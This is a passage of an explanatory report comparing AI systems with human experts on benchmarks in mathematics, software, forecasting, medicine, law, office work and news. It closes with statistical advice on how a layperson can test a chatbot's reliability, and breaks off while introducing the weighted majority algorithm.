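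By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI admitted failing on other major problems but did not disclose how many. Epoch AI's fixed run is more informative, though less spectacular, because it counts every failure.

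Specialists still have to read proofs written in ordinary prose. In 2026 the organisers of First Proof, a test that mathematicians set up, paid experts to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best entry, which combined several companies' models, got six or seven basically right. The graders couldn't settle on an exact number because some proofs had flaws on the border between small and serious. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone got four or five. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 to produce.

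### Software

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
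2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task, because two is the square root of one times four.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

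A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

A system succeeds only half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and its success rate can vary widely between those tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can't tell in advance which group their task belongs to has little better than an even chance of success.

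METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. The chance is 80% when *t* is about 0.32 times *h*, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Margondai and colleagues cite Ord's analysis for a larger gap, roughly fourfold, and METR's own figures for GPT-5 were further apart still, at 2 hours 17 minutes and about 25 minutes.

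Most people would want a professional to succeed more than 80% of the time. Under Ord's model, GPT-5 could complete tasks about two minutes long 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. But the newest values are the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the analysis had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. When METR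 added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks hard enough to test the models.

Even a well-measured time horizon needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

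The human baseline is also weaker than it may sound, because METR's professionals came to each task without background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably have been faster. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and AI systems did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

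In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this difference is growing, citing data OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks at OpenAI that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This is evidence against using METR's chart to predict how much of a programmer's job an AI system could take over. It doesn't show that METR measured wrongly, because Naam's data cover different tasks.

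### Forecasting and the weather

Forecasting tests avoid contamination, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters commit themselves.

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that parliament will pass a tenancy bill by June. If it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

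Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence get worse average scores. If 80% of such bills pass, a forecaster who says 80% each time averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who says 100% each time averages 0.20, because that forecast scores 1 on each bill that fails and 0 on the rest.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI system, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions (lower scores are better). A person who always gave a 72% probability to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.08, and a person who always gave it 68% would score about 0.10. The gap was small, and the institute estimated that AI systems would close it around November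 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a range of uncertainty from December 2025 to January 2028.

GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, and an AI system has since won the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. The win is good evidence that the best AI forecasters can compete with very good human ones, but weaker evidence that they are better, because the number of questions is limited and the winner of a tournament with many entrants has usually been lucky as well as skilful.

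Weather forecasts are the easiest for a layperson to check, and AI has done well at them. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2024 that GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, which covered quantities such as temperature and wind speed up to 15 days ahead. The European system is a computer simulation based on atmospheric physics, so GenCast was compared with the experts' best tool, not with human forecasters.

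AI weather models learn from past weather, so they are less reliable for unprecedented events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the European centre's physics-based model did better than leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. A person who checked an AI forecast every day for a year might find it excellent but learn almost nothing about how well it would predict the worst storm in a century.

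### Research and data science

Research combines work that a computer can check with decisions that it can't, such as which experiment to run and how to interpret the results. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

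Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. But METR found a similar weakness in its next set of tests, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the new tests included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Yet when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

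*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison whose results a program could score. In October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams spent ten days on 17 data-science challenges from six industries, such as predicting which hospital patients would need to be readmitted. The teams could use any AI tools. The researchers then ran AI systems alone on the same challenges and worked out where each would have finished in the competition. The best three would have come 9th, 10th and 11th.

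Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential, but the conditions favoured the human teams. An agent had ten minutes for each challenge, and the organisers had built the data so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the industry. The teams also used AI themselves, so the competition compared people working with AI against AI alone.

Part of the agents' lead over the average team may come simply from attempting every challenge, because a team that skipped a challenge got 0 for it. Otherwise, a team's score for each challenge depended on its rank, from 1 for the best entry down towards 0. The median team's overall score was 0.156, against 0.510 for MorphMind, the best agent, and 0.860 for the winning team.

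### How uneven performance is within one field

An overall score can hide large differences between tasks that look alike to an outsider. In AgentDS, an agent called Julius AI scored 0.786 at judging the complexity of insurance claims, ahead of most teams that entered, but zero at detecting insurance fraud. Insurance managers would form opposite opinions of it depending on which of these tasks they tried. GPT-5.5 scored 0.933 at predicting the shelf life of food and close to zero on several other challenges.

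AI systems can also rank differently from one technical field to the next. Epoch AI's *AI in math* combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and software. In September 2026, Astra led in mathematics with a record 170, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The gap is widest in mathematics. In the same month that Astra got 40 of 41 FrontierMath problems right, Epoch AI reported that Astra had solved 2 of 68 open problems. Both sets would look impossibly hard to a layperson, who could not tell from the problems themselves that Astra was almost certain to solve the first kind and very likely to fail at the second.

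## AI and experts in medicine, law, office work and news

In medicine, law and most office work, a qualified person usually has to judge whether an answer is good, and qualified people often disagree. The result of a comparison between AI and experts therefore depends heavily on what the graders looked at and what they had to decide. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test of office work but on 6% of the projects in another, although the graders in both compared its work with a professional's.

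### Medicine

In *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025, Takita and colleagues published the broadest comparison of AI with doctors. They pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024 that measured how often generative AI models reached the right diagnosis. On average the models were right 52.1% of the time, about as often as doctors who were not experts in the relevant specialty. Expert doctors scored 15.8 percentage points higher than the models (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1 points).

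These figures are out of date, since most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They were weak evidence even when they were new. Takita and colleagues rated about three-quarters of the studies at high risk of bias, often because they used few cases or because nobody could tell whether the model had seen the cases in training.

The 2025 Microsoft study, in which an AI system far outscored generalist physicians on published hospital cases, used a more realistic procedure than most. Nori and colleagues gave the system and the physicians only a short description of each patient, and both had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before naming a diagnosis. In one configuration, the system was right in 80% of cases and spent about 20% less on tests than the physicians. But the information about each patient came from a written case report, so neither the system nor the physicians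 had to examine a patient or notice anything the report left out.

OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, studied AI in ordinary practice. Their 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal according to how serious a problem it found. Independent doctors then graded the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

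The patients' own reports gave weaker evidence that the tool helped. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it doesn't show how well the tool would work without a clinician to ignore its bad suggestions.

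Scores for current AI systems often lack a human baseline. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, ahead of 58.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another OpenAI model did the grading, and the published table has no score for doctors. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, publishes a set of rankings called *Benchmarks*. It includes long healthcare assignments in which the system must work out for itself what needs doing. Claude Opus 5.5 led on these in November 2026 with 48.3%. Fable 5.1 scored 31.2% and Astra 28.4%, the reverse of their order on HealthBench Professional. Without a score for doctors on the same assignments, a reader can't tell whether 48.3% is better or worse than a doctor would do.

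### When a layperson uses the chatbot

All these studies questioned the AI system in a professional's words. In a randomised trial, Andrew Bean of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people ask the questions. The trial appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios describing someone with symptoms, and each participant had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

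When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group did in about 47% of cases.

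Some of the accuracy was lost because of how people described their symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out relevant information. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. As a result of both problems, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, down from 94.9% when they had the full scenario.

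Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. A chatbot typically named two or three possible conditions, most of them wrong, and participants lacked the medical knowledge to choose between them. If a model mentions a relevant condition in 70% of conversations and the user keeps it in half of those, the user names a relevant condition 35% of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

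The trial has limits. The participants were healthy people playing a part, and someone who is ill may describe their symptoms more fully or more confusedly. All three models date from 2024, and newer systems may ask for missing facts more often. OpenAI says Astra asks pointed questions when the answer could change the result, but this is the developer's description, not a trial result.

The first problem also affects the tenant. The tenant copied the exact lease clause into the chatbot instead of summarizing it, but whether a court would enforce the clause could also depend on where the flat is, when the lease began, or what the landlord said in an email. A tenant who doesn't know that these facts matter may not mention them, whereas a lawyer would ask about them. Benchmark questions already contain every relevant fact, so a benchmark score is likely to be higher than the reliability the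 tenant gets.

### Law

In *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. These tools search a database of real legal documents before answering, which the publishers had advertised as a remedy for invented cases. The researchers asked each tool about 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support what it said.

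In a study of legal AI tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. In one answer, Lexis+ AI stated a rule on abortion from a case that the US Supreme Court had since overruled. The case was real, so a layperson who looked it up would have found it and might have felt reassured. The tested versions are now more than two years old. No lawyers answered the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether the tools failed more often than lawyers.

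The company Vals AI has published comparisons that do include lawyers. For its first legal report, in February 2025, law firms supplied the questions and lawyers answered them without AI. The best tool, from the company Harvey, scored 94.8% on questions about the contents of a document, against 70.1% for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at marking up changes to a contract, scoring 79.7% against 65% for the best tool.

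The second report, published in October 2025, covered legal research, which is closer to the tenant's problem. Lawyers scored 69% on about 200 questions about American law, while ChatGPT and three specialised tools scored between 74% and 78%. Companies chose whether to enter their products in either report, so the results may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a whole. The questions also came from people who knew how to ask a legal question, which the Oxford trial suggests is a considerable advantage.

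In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since kept a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it held more than 700 decisions, many involving people who represented themselves. The mistake is therefore common enough to matter, and some lawyers don't catch it. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI, and it leaves out any invention that a court missed.

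Newer tests of legal work set harder tasks but, like the medical tests, often include no score for human lawyers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a results page from November 2026, also lists the company's own test of legal workflows, on which Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 46.0%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes a separate legal test built from 120 of Harvey's private tasks. That test gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This rule suits a layperson, who would probably not notice the hallucination and would act on the rest of the work.

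### Office work: comparing single documents

The best-known test of office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, accountants and film editors, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the document or other product that the professional made in response. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

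For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation graded the work:

1. A grader receives the request, the reference files, and two or more finished pieces of work without labels.
2. The grader ranks them and explains the ranking. One comparison takes more than an hour on average.
3. Each AI system does each task three times, and three graders compare each attempt with the professional's version.
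4. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the AI system's work or calls a tie.

In the original study, the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so the human experts still won most of the comparisons, as Margondai and colleagues point out. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* A few months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has no GDPval score.

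A score of 84.9% means that graders preferred the professional's version in about 15% of comparisons. It doesn't mean that 85% of the documents were correct, because a flawed document can beat a worse one. The graders' preferences also reflect style and layout. In the original study, Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two graders judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time. The researchers also couldn't make the comparison completely blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok, a model from xAI, sometimes mentioned its own name.

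Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that each request includes all the information the system needs, whereas in a real job much of the effort goes into finding out what the task is. The model did worse when they gave it less context. This resembles the first problem in the Oxford trial, and it would affect anyone who isn't sure what to ask for.

A score called GDPval-AA is easy to confuse with GDPval's win rate. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's tasks but compares AI systems only with one another. It turns the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a grader prefers system A to system B is

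chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is A's rating minus B's. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, so *d* is 266 and the chance that a grader would prefer its work to DeepSeek's is about 82%. That 82% looks like a GDPval win rate but says nothing about professionals. If every system on the list were worse than a trainee, the ratings could be exactly the same. Brand and Burnham add that the version they examined had an AI model as its judge.

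Rankings can also depend on the kind of office work. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Astra's rating on GDPval-AA was about 45 points lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of projects lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files, Astra's rating was about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Office work: judging whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them from the hiring site Upwork. The work includes product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. The AI system gets the client's brief and files, and must deliver everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and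 decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

At the launch in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this update to July and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. The systems had up to 24 hours for each project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, so a lack of time or software probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

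One of GPT-5.5's failures shows how a lay client could be fooled. The brief asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a 3D model that was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the model in the right program would have seen its flaws. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and compared it with the human evaluators. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the humans did.

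The Berkeley-led test *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from projects that had occupied experts for days or weeks. It covers 55 fields, and programs score most of the work by comparing it with an expert's hidden reference. In June 2026 the best set-up, which used GPT-5.5, completed 24.0% of the public tasks in full. Snorkel AI reported in November that, on a revised set of 122 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon had completed 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and Astra 42.6%. OpenAI's own table lists 59.3% for Astra but doesn't show whether that figure includes partial credit.

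Both tests use a professional's finished project as the standard, so the professional counts as scoring 100%. Another freelancer given the same project might well score lower, especially if people offered the researchers their better work. The low scores therefore show that AI systems usually fail to deliver a finished project, but not how often a newly hired professional would fail.

### Why the scores for office work differ so much

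GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Task length can't be the main reason for the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, although the median GDPval task takes an expert 2.34 hours by the estimate in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), against 11.5 hours for the Remote Labor Index. Within the Remote Labor Index, AI systems succeeded at least as often on projects that had taken people longer. *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced a test with tasks for bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers that take about two hours, close to the GDPval median. In February 2026 the top score on it was 30%, while the top score on GDPval was 74%.

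The type of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which language models do well and which usually produce a document or a spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index uses projects whose results evaluators could inspect by looking or listening, so it has much more design, video and 3D modelling. GDPval is therefore more relevant to someone who wants a letter drafted, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to someone who wants a kitchen designed.

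Another reason is that the two benchmarks treat small mistakes differently. On GDPval, work with one mistake can still win if the professional's version is worse. Agents' Last Exam counts a task as complete only if every part gets full credit. Suppose a project has ten parts and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of projects. Actual scores show a similar gap. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% with partial credit but completed only 45.9% of the tasks. Partly correct work may be good enough for a professional who can find and fix the faulty part, but the completion rate is the relevant figure for a layperson who can't.

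Test-makers also choose tasks for their difficulty. APEX-Agents uses tasks that were rewritten to be harder for AI models, and it places the necessary files among many irrelevant ones. Agents' Last Exam includes a group of tasks that nearly every system fails. Scores on such tests are weak evidence of how well AI systems do routine work.

Some professional work also requires noticing problems the client hasn't mentioned. Surge AI tests this with 50 tax assignments that require a system to search a client's records for issues the client may have overlooked. The best system, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the requirements in 10.8% of its attempts. There is no score for human tax advisers to compare this with, and Surge AI sells the test data, so it has some interest in showing that AI still needs training. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of relying on a chatbot to point out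 what you forgot to ask.

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may offer more direct evidence on how performance on the parts of a project relates to performance on the whole, because it scores each stage as well as the final package. It covers only 11 projects, including drafting legal contracts and reporting on drug safety.

### News

People also ask AI systems about current events, and the answers can be wrong because a system's information is out of date. In February 2025 the BBC published a study in which its journalists graded four AI assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers.

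The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC repeated the study on a larger scale and published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated fact from opinion, and gave enough context.

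The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though the problem wasn't always a factual error. The most common fault was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading citation, which affected 31% of all answers, while 20% had major problems of accuracy. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Some assistants still named Francis as the current pope weeks after he died. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since the first study.

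The journalists did not grade human news reports by the same criteria, so the study has no human baseline. Public broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for readers and object to how AI companies use their articles, which gives them some reason to be strict. The answers date from May and June 2025, and several new generations of models have come out since. But a layperson can check some of the findings without a journalist's help, such as whether an assistant correctly said who the pope was.

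The main results from the four fields are below.

| Field and task | Human baseline | Result | Date | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: diagnosis, 83 pooled studies | Doctors, expert and non-expert | AI right 52.1% of the time; level with non-experts, 15.8 points below experts | Studies to June 2024 | Takita and colleagues |
| Medicine: 304 difficult published cases | 21 generalists without search or colleagues | AI 80% to 85.5%, physicians 20% | 2025 | Microsoft |
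| Medicine: visits to Nairobi clinics | Clinicians without the AI tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool | 2025 | OpenAI and Penda Health |
| Medicine: laypeople judging symptoms | Laypeople using their usual methods | Relevant condition named: model alone 94.9%, chatbot users under 34.5%, control group about 47% | 2025, models from 2024 | Bean and colleagues, Oxford |
| Law: research tools | None | Hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers | 2024 | Magesh and colleagues |
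| Law: research questions | Lawyers without AI | AI 74% to 78%, lawyers 69% | October 2025 | Vals AI |
| Office work: single documents (GDPval) | Professionals in the same occupation | GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% | 2026 | OpenAI |
| Office work: freelance projects | The freelancer's own finished work | Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety and Scale |
| Office work: experts' past projects | The expert's own finished work | Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% | November 2026 | Snorkel AI and Berkeley |
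| News: questions on current events | None | Significant problems in 45% of answers | 2025 | EBU and BBC |

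## Testing a system on questions whose answers you can learn

None of the published tests covered whether a court would enforce a deposit clause like the tenant's. The tenant can run a small test by asking the AI system similar questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The result will apply to the version and settings the tenant uses, which is rarely true of a published score.

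### Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

Past cases are usually the easiest source of questions. Courts and tribunals publish many of their decisions, so the tenant can describe the facts of an old deposit dispute, leave out the result, and ask the system who won. Cases due to be decided in the next few weeks are better, because nobody knows the result when the system answers, but the tenant has to wait for the rulings. If there are too few of either, the tenant can pay a housing lawyer to answer a random sample of questions and compare the system's answers with the lawyer's.

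The lawyer will make mistakes too, and this distorts the score. Suppose the lawyer and the system each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (81% of the time) or both are wrong (1%), so the system will appear to be 82% reliable instead of 90%.

A sound test follows these steps:

1. Write down the system's version and settings, the date, and the kind of question the test covers.
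2. Choose the questions by a rule, such as "the 30 most recent decisions about deposits", and not because they look interesting.
3. Decide in advance what counts as a right answer, and how to count refusals and vague answers.
4. Ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and keep every answer.
5. Ask a friend to remove the systems' names and shuffle the answers, then score them without knowing which system gave which.
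6. Repeat the test, with some new questions, when the developer updates the system.

The fifth step matters most when the tenant is comparing systems, because someone who already prefers one may interpret its unclear answers more favorably.

### How much a score can show

Suppose the system gets 27 of 30 questions right. Its reliability on such questions may not be 90%, because a different 30 questions could have produced a different score. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several ways of calculating one, using simulated tests in which they knew the true reliability. The usual textbook interval was too narrow in small tests. When a system gets every question right, that interval even shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved the system perfect. They recommend either a Bayesian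 interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 30, this comes to (0.964 ± 0.125) / 1.128, or about 74% to 97%. If many people ran tests like this one, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true reliability.

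The Bayesian method starts from what the tenant believed before the test, called the prior. Under an even prior, every reliability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the tenant's best estimate is (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *w* + 2), which for 27 right and 3 wrong is 28/32, or 87.5%. The full result is a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, which gives a 95% probability that the reliability is between about 74% and 96%. The two methods nearly agree here, but someone with good evidence from elsewhere could start from a different prior and reach a different range.

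The tenant can also do the same update using odds. Suppose the tenant thinks the system is equally likely to be 90% or 70% reliable. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third. After 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones, the odds are about 33 to 1 that the system is 90% reliable.

A small test can expose a poor system, but it can't distinguish a system that is 90% reliable from one that is 95% reliable. If those are the two possibilities, the same 30 answers favour 90% by odds of only about 1.9 to 1. The tenant would need about 250 questions to give a 95% reliable system a roughly four in five chance of scoring well enough for the Wilson interval to exclude 90%. About 35 questions give a 90% reliable system the same chance of excluding 70%.

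### When the system makes no mistakes

A system that gets all 60 questions in a test right could still have an error rate of about 5%. With that error rate, it would have a just under 5% chance (0.95^60) of making no mistakes on the test. Under the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, the upper limit of the 95% interval for an event's rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. Because this is an upper limit, the true rate may be far lower.

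Medical researchers use the rule to plan studies of rare side effects. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident only that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

The tenant could miss rare but serious mistakes for the same reason. If the system gives disastrous advice once in every 200 answers, a test of 60 questions will miss this about 74% of the time. The tenant would need about 600 questions without such a mistake to bring the upper limit on its rate down to 1 in 200. The tenant can make better use of a small test by including more cases in which a wrong answer would have cost someone a lot of money, and scoring those separately.

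*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a test that finds no errors in an AI system. If the tenant scores only whether the system named the winner of each case, the test won't detect a statute that the system invented in its reasons.

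### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose the tenant gives two systems the same 50 questions. System A gets 44 right and system B gets 38. Their Wilson intervals are about 76% to 94% and 63% to 86%, which overlap. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that checking for overlap doesn't settle which system is better, and recommends comparing the systems question by question. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others for both systems.

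Only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. Suppose systems A and B were both right on 37 questions and both wrong on 5, while A alone was right on 7 and B alone on 1. If the systems were equally good, each of the 8 questions on which their results differed would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1, in either direction, would happen about 7% of the time. The result is therefore fairly good but not conclusive evidence that A is better.

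The same totals could have come from 12 questions that only A got right and 6 that only B got right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 24% of the time, so the evidence would be weaker. This is one reason to keep every answer as well as the totals.

Luck also matters more when the tenant compares many systems. A system that is 80% reliable has about a 12% chance of getting at least 27 of 30 questions right. If the tenant tests ten such systems and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 73% chance that at least one scores that well. Real systems often make the same mistakes, which lowers this chance, but the tenant should still test the top-scoring system on new questions before believing its score.

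### Adjusting trust after each outcome

Someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of question can keep updating the record. Imagine a volunteer at a tenants' advice desk, with no legal training, who asks three AI systems each week whether a tribunal will rule for the tenant or the landlord in a pending case, and later learns the result. Computer scientists call this problem "prediction with expert advice". *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes a simple solution called the weighted majority algorithm.

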